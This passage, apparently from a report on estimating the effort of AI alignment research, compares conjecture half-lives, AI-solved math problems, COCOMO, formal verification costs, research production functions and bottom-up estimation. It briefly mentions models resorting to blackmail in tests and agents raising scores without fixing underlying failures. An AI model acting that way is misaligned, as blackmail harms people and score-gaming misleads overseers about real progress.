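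Earlier safety problems in machine learning are closer to alignment in subject, but their outcomes varied widely. Leike reported that Anthropic largely stopped its models from resorting to blackmail in tests by adding some training data. Adversarial examples, which are inputs such as slightly altered photographs that make a model give wrong answers, have been much harder to deal with. Researchers described them in modern neural networks in 2013 and still had no general defence a decade later. An average of two such different cases would not represent either one. There is also no public record of the researcher-hours spent on either problem, so forecasters can't yet use this class of problems to estimate effort.

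Mathematical conjectures have much better records, since journals date their proofs and mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's page for the research group AI Impacts, lists when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. The group updated the list in 2020. Leaving out the unsolved conjectures would have made the typical wait look too short, so the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that also counts the years an unsolved conjecture has been open.

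The data fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after someone proposed them. The probability that a conjecture is still open after *t* years is then

2^(−*t*/117)

and its chance of being solved in any given year is about 0.6%, however long it has been open. Bergal suggests that the data could inform a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematics. If alignment had been one of these conjectures in 2022, it would have had an 8.5% chance of being solved by 2037, the date at which the London organisers' curve gave 50%. OpenAI's four-year goal would have had a 2.3% chance.

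Wikipedia's conjectures may well be unusually hard, because a problem often becomes famous by resisting solution. If so, those percentages are too pessimistic. Bergal lists this bias and an opposite one, that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. The dates can also be wrong. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list.

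Even perfectly accurate dates would show elapsed time rather than effort. If two conjectures each stay open for 50 years, they count the same toward the half-life, even if one person spent a single year on the first and 200 people worked on the second throughout.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, the human record became a very poor guide to how quickly open problems in mathematics would be resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved, whether by people or AI systems. In the previous six months, 32 were resolved, most of them in a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

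With a half-life of 117 years, the expected number of solutions in six months is 0.3. That half-life was not obviously wrong for the period before AI. It implies about 18 solutions per 100 problems over 34 years, and djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025 is below 32. This is only a rough check because the two lists contain different problems. If 32% of problems were solved every six months, the half-life would be about 11 months. The pace might slow, because AI may have solved the easier problems first, or speed up as the models improve.

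Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results that djbinder counted, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that AI mainly solved problems that a single counterexample could settle.

Forecasters who followed individual problems were also far off. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's Claude models in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast was for the 2040s in July and for 2035 just before the announcement. Many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts regularly, so Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

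Mowshowitz also describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The half-life of 117 years gives 0.065% for 40 days, so Claude's forecast was about right for a typical conjecture in the human era. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest error was to ignore the question itself as evidence, since someone who asks about a proof in the next 40 days may have heard that one already exists.

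### What the old durations still measure

How long a problem stays open depends on its difficulty, the number of researchers working on it, and the tools they have. AI changed the tools and the amount of labour within months, while the problems stayed the same. Suppose somebody posed a conjecture in 2000 and an AI system solved it in October 2026 with three hours of computing. The recorded duration would be 26 years, almost all of it before the AI system existed. A planner who used that duration to forecast the work of new AI systems would greatly overestimate the time needed.

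On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. At least one result, a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that it needed far more computing.

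These figures are closer to what an effort forecaster needs because they measure labour instead of waiting time, but a planner also has to count the failed attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9% of them. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. The gap could be due to different problems or to the amount of computing, since OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents. A planner who borrows a success rate therefore has to know which problems it came from and how much computing went into each.

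Alignment might not speed up as much as mathematics has. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard those that fail. Complete formal proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's results. An agent can also test many approaches to outcome-gradable alignment problems, although it can sometimes raise a score without fixing the underlying failure. The hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe have no such check, so people might still need months to judge what agents produce in an afternoon.

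Stating a problem clearly can itself take human work. Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one. In alignment, too, some of the effort will go into deciding what counts as a solution before an agent has a definite problem to solve.

A planner should choose a separate reference class for each kind of task in an alignment program. The best class for an outcome-gradable problem is recent attempts by similar agents on similar problems, including failed attempts. The best class for a safety assessment is earlier assessments, with human reviewers' hours recorded separately from the agents' hours. Old precedents may still help estimate the reviewers' hours, as long as people still review in much the same way.

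Recent precedents will be scarce, however. Shepperd and Schofield's results suggest collecting about ten projects, but by the time one company has finished ten safety assessments, it may have replaced its agents several times. Companies could reach ten sooner by pooling their records. In the European Space Agency data, Briand and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between estimates based on a single company's projects and those based on projects from many organisations. It is not known whether this holds for AI companies, but they could find out by sharing records of the hours and computing that each assessment took.

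Finding even one close precedent for conceptual alignment research is hard. Philosophers work on similar questions, but they agree that they have answered few of them, and nobody recorded how many hours those answers took. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen advise that people who can't find a very similar precedent may predict more accurately by splitting the work into parts.

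## Estimating with formulas fitted to past projects

A planner may have records of many past projects, none of which closely matches the new one. Those records can still show how effort changes with size. The planner fits a parametric model to them, usually in the form given earlier:

effort = *a* × size^*b* × adjustment factor

### Where the formula comes from

This form follows from assuming that every doubling of size multiplies effort by the same number, *k*. A project that is 2^*n* times as large then takes *k*^*n* times the effort, so effort is proportional to size^*b*, where *b* is the base-2 logarithm of *k*. For example, *b* is 1 if doubling the size doubles the effort, and 1.2 if it multiplies the effort by 2.3. The constant *a* is the effort for a project of size 1.

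The adjustment factor is based on a similar assumption, that a feature such as inexperienced staff changes effort by the same percentage in small and large projects. Percentage changes multiply, so the factor is a product with one term for each feature.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(effort) = log(*a*) + *b* × log(size) + log(adjustment factor)

Without the adjustment, past projects should lie near a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of effort against the logarithm of size. The slope of the line is *b*, which an analyst can estimate with ordinary regression. Suppose a project of size 10 took 12 months of labour and one of size 40 took 60. The second project was four times as large and took five times as much labour, so *b* = log(5)/log(4) = 1.16, and *a* = 12/10^1.16 = 0.83.

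### COCOMO, from start to finish

The best-known parametric model is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 with data on 63 projects. According to Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, it began in 1976, when a manager at the aerospace company TRW told Boehm about signing proposals with software budgets of over $50 million, even though nobody could explain why the figure was $50 million and not $30 million or $100 million.

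The basic version of COCOMO measures size in thousands of lines of code and has different constants for different kinds of project. For a small in-house project, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. A program of 32,000 lines therefore needs

2.4 × 32^1.05 = 2.4 × 38.05 = 91 person-months

A COCOMO month is 152 working hours, so the estimate of about 91 person-months is about 13,900 hours. A second formula gives the elapsed time in months as 2.5 × 91^0.38, or about 14, which implies an average staff of six or seven. For software that has to work within tight hardware and operating constraints, the constants in the effort formula are 3.6 and 1.20, and the same 32,000 lines need 230 person-months.

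An exponent above 1 means large projects take more effort per line of code than small ones. With an exponent of 1.05, a program ten times as large takes 11.2 times the effort, and with an exponent of 1.20 it takes 15.8 times the effort. Larger projects need more coordination, and each new part of a program can interfere with more existing parts.

In COCOMO II, which Boehm and colleagues released in 2000 after collecting data on 161 projects, the exponent depends on the project:

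effort = 2.94 × size^(0.91 + 0.01 × sum of 5 scale factors) × product of 17 multipliers

The scale factors describe how familiar the kind of software is, how flexible the requirements are, how many design risks the team has already resolved, how well its members cooperate and how mature its working process is. With middling ratings on all five, the exponent is 1.10, and 32,000 lines take 133 person-months. Very low ratings raise the exponent to 1.23. Very high ratings lower it to 0.97, so larger projects take slightly less effort per line than smaller ones. Each multiplier changes effort by a fixed percentage. For example, the lowest rating for the analysts' ability multiplies effort by 1.42, which raises the 133 person-months to 189.

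COCOMO II makes only a small allowance for novelty. If a team has never built this kind of software before, the exponent rises from 1.10 to 1.12, which adds 9% to the effort at this size. That may be reasonable for a company writing its first payroll system, but it seems too small for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### COCOMO against newer methods

By 2016, researchers had spent decades developing alternatives to COCOMO. Menzies and colleagues, who included Boehm, tested whether any of these alternatives did better. They used four data sets with a total of 265 projects, each described by COCOMO's features. To predict the effort for each project, they fitted the newer methods to the other projects in the same data set, but kept COCOMO II's constants from 2000.

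The scores below are 100 minus the standardised accuracy described earlier, so 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than random guessing. The regression tree repeatedly splits past projects into groups with similar effort, and predicts that a new project will take the average effort of the group it falls into.

| Data set | Projects | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | Linear regression |
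|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, up to 2010 | 17 | 34 | 46 | 49 | 90 |
| COCOMO users, up to 2005 | 93 | 13 | 14 | 22 | 94 |
| NASA, up to 1993 | 92 | 15 | 34 | 33 | 53 |
| Boehm's original projects | 63 | 3 | 13 | 30 | 75 |

No method beat COCOMO II by a statistically significant margin on any data set, though the regression tree tied with it on two. Two newer methods, which discard unusual projects before looking for analogies, scored 87 and 100 on the smallest data set and between 15 and 43 on the others. Size alone was a weaker guide, with estimates based on the three projects closest in lines of code scoring between 14 and 47.

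The comparison favoured COCOMO more than it appears to. Boehm's original projects were among those used to build COCOMO II, so the score of 3 isn't a fair test. Boehm also chose the features that describe every project. COCOMO II's constants came from 161 projects, while the newer methods had at most 92 to learn from, and only 16 in the smallest data set. The study therefore doesn't show that a power law describes software work better than a regression tree, but it does support the conclusion Menzies and colleagues emphasise, that the choice of data to collect may matter more than the choice of method.

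### When the size is a guess

Before a project starts, somebody has to guess how many lines of code it will need. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (Mathew, Menzies and Hihn, 2016) reports how wrong such guesses were in 50 US defence projects and 14 NASA projects. All but one were within 100% of the actual size, and the remaining one was for a NASA program that ended up 236% larger than predicted.

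Mathew and colleagues then replaced each recorded size in the same 265 projects with a random one between zero and twice the true value. COCOMO II's error score rose from 43 to 68 on the smallest data set, from 13 to 26 and from 14 to 27 on the two largest, and from 3 to 8 on Boehm's original projects. The error roughly doubled on most of the data sets, and in the researchers' own rankings size errors of 80% or more made the estimates significantly worse on all four. They nevertheless call the effect minor and say that it isn't statistically significant.

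For a single project, nothing offsets an error in the size estimate. If a program turns out twice as large as planned and the exponent is 1.10, the effort will be 2.1 times the estimate. The other inputs also matter a great deal, as Mathew and colleagues say. Menzies and colleagues calculate that for a program of a given size, COCOMO II's highest possible estimate is more than 800 times its lowest, though no real project would get the worst rating on everything.

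Alignment planners may make much larger size errors than NASA did. If a program needs ten times as many experiments as expected, the same exponent gives 12.6 times the effort. Mathew and colleagues accept that their study would need repeating if size errors exceeded 100%.

### Too many constants, too few projects

The formula in the earlier example fitted both projects perfectly only because it had two constants to choose. It would have fitted any other two projects just as well, even if someone had recorded their effort wrongly. This is an example of overfitting, in which a model with many constants matches the quirks of past projects as well as their real pattern, and so predicts new projects badly.

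Models of project effort overfit easily because the data sets have many features and few projects. The smallest NASA data set describes 17 projects with 23 features each, so a regression with a separate coefficient for each feature could match all 17 exactly even if the features were unrelated to effort. Testing each model on a project that wasn't used to fit it, as Menzies and colleagues did, reveals overfitting.

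Local calibration reduces the problem because an organisation keeps COCOMO's constants for the features and refits only *a* and *b* to its own projects. Menzies and colleagues did this with eight randomly chosen projects from each data set and got scores of 40, 19, 17 and 8, in the order of the table, slightly worse than COCOMO II with its original constants. Calibration brought no benefit here, probably because the projects resembled those Boehm had used, but the result still shows that a handful of projects can be enough to set two constants.

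Alignment research has no original constants, so the first teams to use a formula will have to borrow one and correct it. Suppose a company uses a borrowed formula to predict the hours needed for audits of AI models, and its first three audits take 1.5, 2 and 3 times the predicted hours. The natural correction is to multiply *a* by the geometric mean of these ratios, (1.5 × 2 × 3)^(1/3), or about 2.1, and leave the exponent *b* unchanged. Refitting *b* and adding a few multipliers would match the three audits better, but the company would have no reason to trust the new formula's prediction for a fourth.

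### What alignment planners could count

The formula needs a measure of project size. A good measure is one that the planner can count before the work starts, that has units requiring roughly similar effort, and that nobody can inflate without doing more useful work.

Known failures are easy to count, but the effort needed to fix them varies, as the contrast between blackmail and adversarial examples suggests. The count also leaves out failures nobody has discovered.

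A company usually knows how many models it plans to release, so the number of models to audit is the easiest count to forecast, but it is a poor measure of how much work each audit involves. A better measure would multiply the number of models by the number of behaviours to test and by a factor for how capable each model is.

The number of experiments to run is closer to the daily work, but it depends on what earlier experiments find. It is also easy to inflate, especially when AI agents can run thousands. Lines of code can be inflated too, and Mathew and colleagues quote Bill Gates comparing their use as a measure of progress to judging progress on building an aeroplane by its weight.

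Statements to prove are the most precise of the four. If a team wants a mathematical guarantee about part of a system, it can write down exactly what it has to prove, and a computer can check the proof. Only a small part of alignment research currently has this form, but it is the part with the best data on effort.

### Proof effort in verified software

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do and prove that the program meets it. They write the proof in a proof assistant, which checks every step. The most closely studied case is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core that controls access to the hardware. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and that the development to verify them has about 200,000 lines.

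Even for seL4, the effort figure depends on what people count. The usual figure is 20 person-years, but *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) notes that this includes libraries other projects can reuse, and puts verification of the kernel itself at 11 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years, and a cost of about $350 per line of code.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) brings together three studies of how effort in this project related to size. One study compared the length of the specifications with the length of the code for each function that seL4 offers to other programs. Code length rose in proportion to specification length, with a correlation of 0.95 for the more detailed of the two specifications. The researchers also counted function points, a standard measure of what software does for its users,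 from the user manual, but the count was almost useless for predicting code length. A list of "behaviours to test" in an alignment plan is probably closer to a user manual than to a formal specification.

Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found that person-weeks rose in proportion to lines of proof across nine projects connected with seL4. According to Klein and colleagues, proof length explained 91% of the variation in effort between projects. Data from individual changes to the proofs gave an equally good fit, but with a significantly different number of lines per week.

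In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined six bodies of proof, four of them from seL4. In each one, proof length grew with the square of statement size, measured as the number of definitions a statement depends on. Klein and colleagues combine the findings and suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which means *b* = 2 in the standard formula.

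If verification effort grows with the square of specification size, modular design would save a lot of work. Verifying one component with a specification of size 200 would take 200² = 40,000 units of effort, but verifying ten independent components of size 20 would take 10 × 20² = 4,000. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* makes this argument for building an operating system from small modules. The saving would be smaller if the modules depended on each other, because engineers would also have to verify how the modules interact.

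The quadratic relation is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. The researchers used the finished proofs to identify and leave out definitions that appeared in a statement but weren't needed in its proof. An engineer would have to guess these definitions in advance. The constant *a* also varied widely between the six bodies of proof, so it would have to be fitted again for each new kind of project. Klein and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 proof collections found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, mostly in software verification.

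No general formula exists, as an example from pure mathematics shows. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but people needed more than 350 years to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Klein and colleagues cite the theorem as a problem that any formula based on size would badly underestimate. They expect formulas to work only for programs with mathematically simple specifications and a record of similar verified programs.

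### What AI provers changed

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (August 2025) found that language models did well on small proofs but less well as proofs got longer. According to Donaldson, the models improved sharply at the end of that year. By late 2026, agents had completed proofs larger than seL4's.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines. The surviving records cover 2,153 agent-hours and lack about 9% of the sessions. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words.

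The seL4 team wrote 200,000 lines of proof in 20 person-years, or about 10,000 lines per person-year. For xv6, two people worked for 102 days, which is at most 0.56 person-years, so the rate was more than two million lines per person-year. Lines of proof no longer measure the same thing, so this difference doesn't mean that people became 200 times as productive. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents write long, highly specific proofs, which a computer can check faster than short ones that rely on automatic search. When an agent later translated the whole development into another proof language, the result was about half as long. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a tool that more than halves the length of proofs on competition problems.

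Cost per line varies too much to use as a constant. The table includes only spending on AI models, not servers or salaries. The two small proofs come from *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026). The largest comes from *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026), which presents a computer-checked version of a famous proof about three-dimensional shapes.

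| Proof | Lines | AI cost | Cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proof, from a human-written text | 1,938 | $139 | $72 |
| Small proof, from an AI-written text | 2,071 | $140 | $68 |
| xv6 | 1.27 million | under $3,000 | under $2.40 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 3.2 million | about $20,000 | about $6 |

Part of the thirtyfold range comes from pricing. The small proofs were billed by the amount of text the model read and wrote, while the large projects used flat-rate subscriptions. Agent-hours would be a better unit, but of these projects only xv6 has a published figure.

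The amount of human labour now depends more on the statements than on the proofs. A proof assistant rejects a wrong proof, but as Donaldson notes, it can't detect that people gave it the wrong statement to prove. For xv6, the main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions written for the project, plus an existing model of the processor. A careful reader has to check those lines, which are less than 1% of what the agents wrote. Zhang and colleagues split the Poincaré proof into 90 intermediate statements, which mathematicians reviewed while agents worked on the proofs. The main phase took just over two weeks, but it followed months of preparation, including an earlier attempt that produced about 500,000 lines before the team started over.

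Changes to existing work follow the same pattern. Donaldson reports that one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours and involved a change to the specification itself.

A planner would therefore do better with two formulas, one predicting human hours from the number and size of the statements to review, and one predicting agent-hours from the proofs. Nobody seems to have tested whether the quadratic relation still holds when agents write the proofs. The xv6 records can't establish the formula for human hours either, because they include the number of prompts but not the hours worked.

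### Research production functions

All these formulas predict the labour for a fixed amount of output. Economists who study innovation usually ask instead how fast knowledge grows, and how that depends on the number of researchers and on what they already know. The standard research production function is

progress per month = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the stock of results so far, *R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* measures the researchers' general productivity. *λ* describes the effect of more people working at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the staff less than doubles the progress. *φ* describes the effect of earlier results on later ones. It is positive if earlier results make the next ones easier to find, and negative if researchers solve the easy problems first, leaving only hard ones.

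In a well-known example from computer chips, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by about 15% (1.15²¹ is roughly 18). If *λ* is 1, this corresponds to *φ* = 0.8 in the formula. Earlier progress helped later research, but not enough to keep up the same percentage growth with the same number of researchers.

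Suppose an alignment team measures progress by the number of failures it has fixed, and has these invented records:

| Fixed so far | Researchers | Fixed in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 6 |
| 25 | 16 | 12 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |

When 25 failures had already been fixed, four times as many researchers fixed twice as many additional failures, so *λ* = log(2)/log(4) = 0.5. With four researchers, progress halved when four times as many failures had already been fixed, so *φ* = −0.5. Putting these values into the first row gives 6 = *θ* × 4^0.5 × 25^−0.5, so *θ* = 15.

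The team can now forecast the work needed to go from 100 fixed failures to 200. Sixteen researchers would fix 60/√*A* failures a month, which is six at the start and about four at the end, so the work would take them 20 months, or 27 researcher-years. Four researchers would need 41 months but only 14 researcher-years, so finishing in half the time takes twice the labour.

When *λ* is 1, hurrying no longer adds effort, and the total effort starting from zero is proportional to *A*^(1−*φ*), which is the formula from the beginning of this section with *b* = 1 − *φ*. A *φ* of −0.5 gives an exponent of 1.5, this time because the problems get harder rather than because people have to coordinate.

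A formula with three constants can fit three records perfectly, so a real team would need many more records, including some where the number of researchers and the stock of results don't grow together. In most fields they do, and a regression then can't show whether progress slowed because researchers got in each other's way or because the problems got harder. Economists often deal with this by assuming a value for *λ*. Gan's square-root rule for safety compute is the same kind of assumption.

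An AI company could measure *λ* for its agents instead of assuming it, because it can change their number overnight. For each period, it would have to record researcher-hours, agent-hours and compute separately, because how far one can replace another has to be estimated separately. It would also have to record which model the agents ran on, because a better model changes *θ*, and include failed attempts. Progress would need a measure without a ceiling. The share of headroom closed on a benchmark stops at 100%, so each halving of the remaining failure rate might be a better unit. The company could then give 10, 40 and 160 agents the same set of failures and compare how many each group fixed in a week.

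## Estimating by breaking the work into tasks

Bottom-up estimation needs only a list of tasks and some idea of how long each one takes. A planner can therefore use it without the records of whole projects that analogies and formulas require. In research, listing the tasks is the hard part, because each result can change what the researchers have to do next.

### The procedure

The total should include an allowance for overhead and unexpected work on top of the estimates for the listed tasks. A standard list helps people remember the less interesting tasks. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen studied a large international IT consultancy that divided most of its projects into nine parts: administration, meetings, analysis, design, programming, database work, testing, documentation and installation. Some teams estimated the parts in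 the order they would do them. Others estimated the programming first, often screen by screen, and set the remaining parts as percentages of it. Neither order gave clearly better estimates.

### Why most likely values don't add up

Suppose a research task has a 60% chance of taking 10 hours, a 30% chance of taking 20 hours, and a 10% chance of taking 60 hours. The mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 18 hours, so ten such tasks take 180 hours on average. A planner who adds up the most likely durations might budget only 100 hours. The work will fit that budget only if all ten tasks take 10 hours each, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

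Adding up medians also underestimates the total. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's commuting example, the expected total for 200 drives is 133 hours. Adding up the most likely time of 30 minutes per drive gives 100 hours, and adding up the median of 37 minutes gives 123. When they simulated a year of driving 1,000 times, even the quickest year took well over 100 hours.

A project can overrun even if its staff overestimate most of the tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an IT project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. A 30-hour task that takes ten times as long adds 270 hours, while one that takes a tenth of the time saves only 27.

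Means are harder to judge than most likely values, so planners often calculate them from three guesses:

mean = (best case + 4 × most likely + worst case) / 6

For the research task above, this gives (10 + 40 + 60)/6 = 18.3 hours, close to the true mean. The formula works only if the planner knows the worst case, and people tend to choose one that is too mild. In one study, students gave ranges that should have contained the actual time in 98% of cases, but the ranges contained it in only 57%. A planner who thought the worst case was 30 hours would calculate a mean of 13.3 hours and budget 133 hours for ten tasks instead of 180.

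Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen prefer to calculate the mean from past errors. Suppose half of a team's earlier tasks took less than 130% of their estimates, and 90% took less than 200%. If effort is log-normal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, whose 90% point lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. The standard deviation, σ, is therefore ln(200/130) / 1.28, or about 0.34. The mean is then 130% × e^(0.34²/2), or about 138%, so the team would enter 138 hours for a task it estimated at 100.

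### Delays with a shared cause

Adding the mean effort for each task gives the right expected total, but the range around that total depends on whether tasks tend to overrun together. When tasks are independent, those that take less effort than expected partly offset those that take more. A shared cause of delay removes much of this offset.

Suppose a program has 100 of the research tasks described above, with a mean total of 1,800 hours. Each task also has a 25% chance of taking twice as long because of faulty testing software, which raises the mean total to 2,250 hours. If every task uses different software, the standard deviation of the total is 209 hours, and a budget of 2,700 hours will nearly always be enough. If all the tasks use the same software, either all of them double or none do. The mean is still 2,250 hours, but the standard deviation rises to 803. Three-quarters of such programs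 will take around 1,800 hours and the rest around 3,600, so a budget of 2,700 hours will be too small about a quarter of the time.

For *n* tasks that each have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two tasks. With 100 independent tasks, *ρ* is 0 and the result is 10σ. The shared software raises *ρ* only to 0.14, yet the result is 38σ. Splitting the work more finely doesn't help much, since it averages out the separate errors and leaves the shared one.

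Overhead often creates this kind of link. If administration time equals 20% of the time spent on other work, it grows whenever the other work does. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recommend including the main dependencies in any simulation of a large project, and say that planners too often leave them out. In alignment research, a flawed evaluation could delay several tasks at once, because researchers would have to repeat every experiment they had scored with it.

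### What splitting does to an estimate

Psychologists have tested how estimates change when people estimate a job in parts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which two groups estimated six small office tasks, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. One group gave a single figure for the first three tasks and a separate figure for each of the last three. The other group gave separate figures for the first three and a single figure for the last three. A second experiment also used office work, but this time people generally underestimated it. The table gives two average errors for each condition.

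| Experiment | Estimated as a whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% and 5% too high | 9% and 10% too high |
| Second | 13% and 26% too low | 0% and 8% too low |

Splitting the work into tasks raised the estimates in both experiments. This made them less accurate in the first, where people were already guessing too high, and more accurate in the second.

One reason for the increase is that people are more likely to overestimate small tasks than large ones, so the total for a job split into small tasks includes several overestimates. Rounding probably doesn't explain this, because the same psychologists found the effect when people marked their estimates on a line instead of writing numbers. Another reason is that a list reminds people of work they would have overlooked. People who had to format a document to match a printed version predicted it would take 8.5 minutes on average,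 but those who first read a list of what it involved, such as italics and special characters, predicted 13 minutes.

Splitting can also fail when people underestimate the work. Leaving a task off the list amounts to estimating it at zero hours, and a detailed plan may make people expect the work to go exactly as they imagined it. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, describes mixed evidence on whether listing the parts of a task helps. Listing seems to help less when the parts are few or easy, or when the work is far in the future. The last condition is a problem for alignment planners, who may need to estimate the effort of a safety assessment for a model that nobody will train for another two years.

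Checklists have better results. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that estimates were 10% too low on average for projects that used checklists, compared with 38% for projects that didn't. Careful managers are probably more likely to use a checklist, which may explain some of that difference. An article on InfoQ, a software news site, recommends tailoring the checklist to the company and combining it with records of past projects, so that people forget fewer activities and allow enough for risk.

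Discussion can also help people identify tasks they had forgotten. Software professionals gave higher and more realistic estimates after talking in small groups, apparently because the groups thought of more activities. Groups of students, however, became more optimistic, perhaps because they talked mainly about how they would succeed.

Asking people what might go wrong does not reliably improve their estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite two studies in which it brought no improvement, and a few in which people who had to name more risks became more optimistic. They attribute the optimism to people struggling to think of more risks and taking the difficulty as a sign that the project is safe. A better approach is to ask first how long the work would take under ideal conditions, and then how long it will really take. In one study of software professionals, this raised the second estimate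 by 30% and made it more realistic.

### Seven teams and two projects

To compare the two approaches, Jørgensen paid the consultancy for the time of seven estimation teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. The teams knew nothing about the two real projects they estimated, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project bottom-up, using the company's nine-part list, and the other top-down, by comparing the whole project with earlier ones. Jørgensen recorded their discussions on video, allowing about 90 minutes for a bottom-up estimate and 60 for a top-down one.

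On the larger project, the mean absolute percentage error was 23% for bottom-up estimates and 45% for top-down ones. On the smaller project, it was 31% and 55%. This measure gives more weight to overestimates, which the top-down teams made more often, but the gap remains when error is measured by the logarithm of estimated over actual effort. By that measure, a typical bottom-up estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.26 and a typical top-down estimate by a factor of 1.57.

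The top-down estimates behind the average differed greatly, depending on whether the team could remember a similar project and how much effort it had taken.

| Approach | Number of estimates | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 7 | 26% |
| Top-down, remembering a similar project and its effort | 2 | 12% |
| Top-down, without such a project | 5 | 67% |

Two estimates are very few, but the pattern fits what the teams said on video. They spent 19% of their top-down discussions looking for similar projects, mostly without success, and the company's database was too hard to search to be useful. In the bottom-up discussions, they spent about half the time working out what the specification required, compared with less than a third in the top-down ones. Jørgensen concludes that companies should estimate bottom-up unless the estimators know of a very similar project.

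Teams that split the work into tasks still relied just as much on intuition to estimate each one. In one discussion, a project manager guessed 40 hours for programming eight user screens. The developer thought each screen would need a day or two, so the manager multiplied 14 hours by eight to get 112, and they settled on 100. Neither mentioned a screen they had built before, and only one of the seven teams referred explicitly to earlier work on similar parts.

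Several features of the experiment may have favoured the bottom-up approach. The participants were used to it, and most had little experience of estimating top-down. Both projects were smaller than the company's average, and most of the estimates were too high. Jørgensen points out that a team that tends to overestimate can become more accurate by forgetting a few tasks. If people underestimate the effort a research program needs, forgotten tasks would make the error larger.

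Listing the tasks also did not help the teams judge how uncertain their estimates were. With both approaches, they were on average 86% confident that the actual effort would fall between their minimum and maximum, but it did so for only three of the seven projects estimated with each approach.

### Story points

Some software teams estimate tasks relative to one another. They give a familiar task 10 story points, and a task that looks half as large gets five. After finishing some of the work, they calculate how many hours a point takes. If the first 40 points took 120 hours, for example, the remaining 200 should take about 600 hours.

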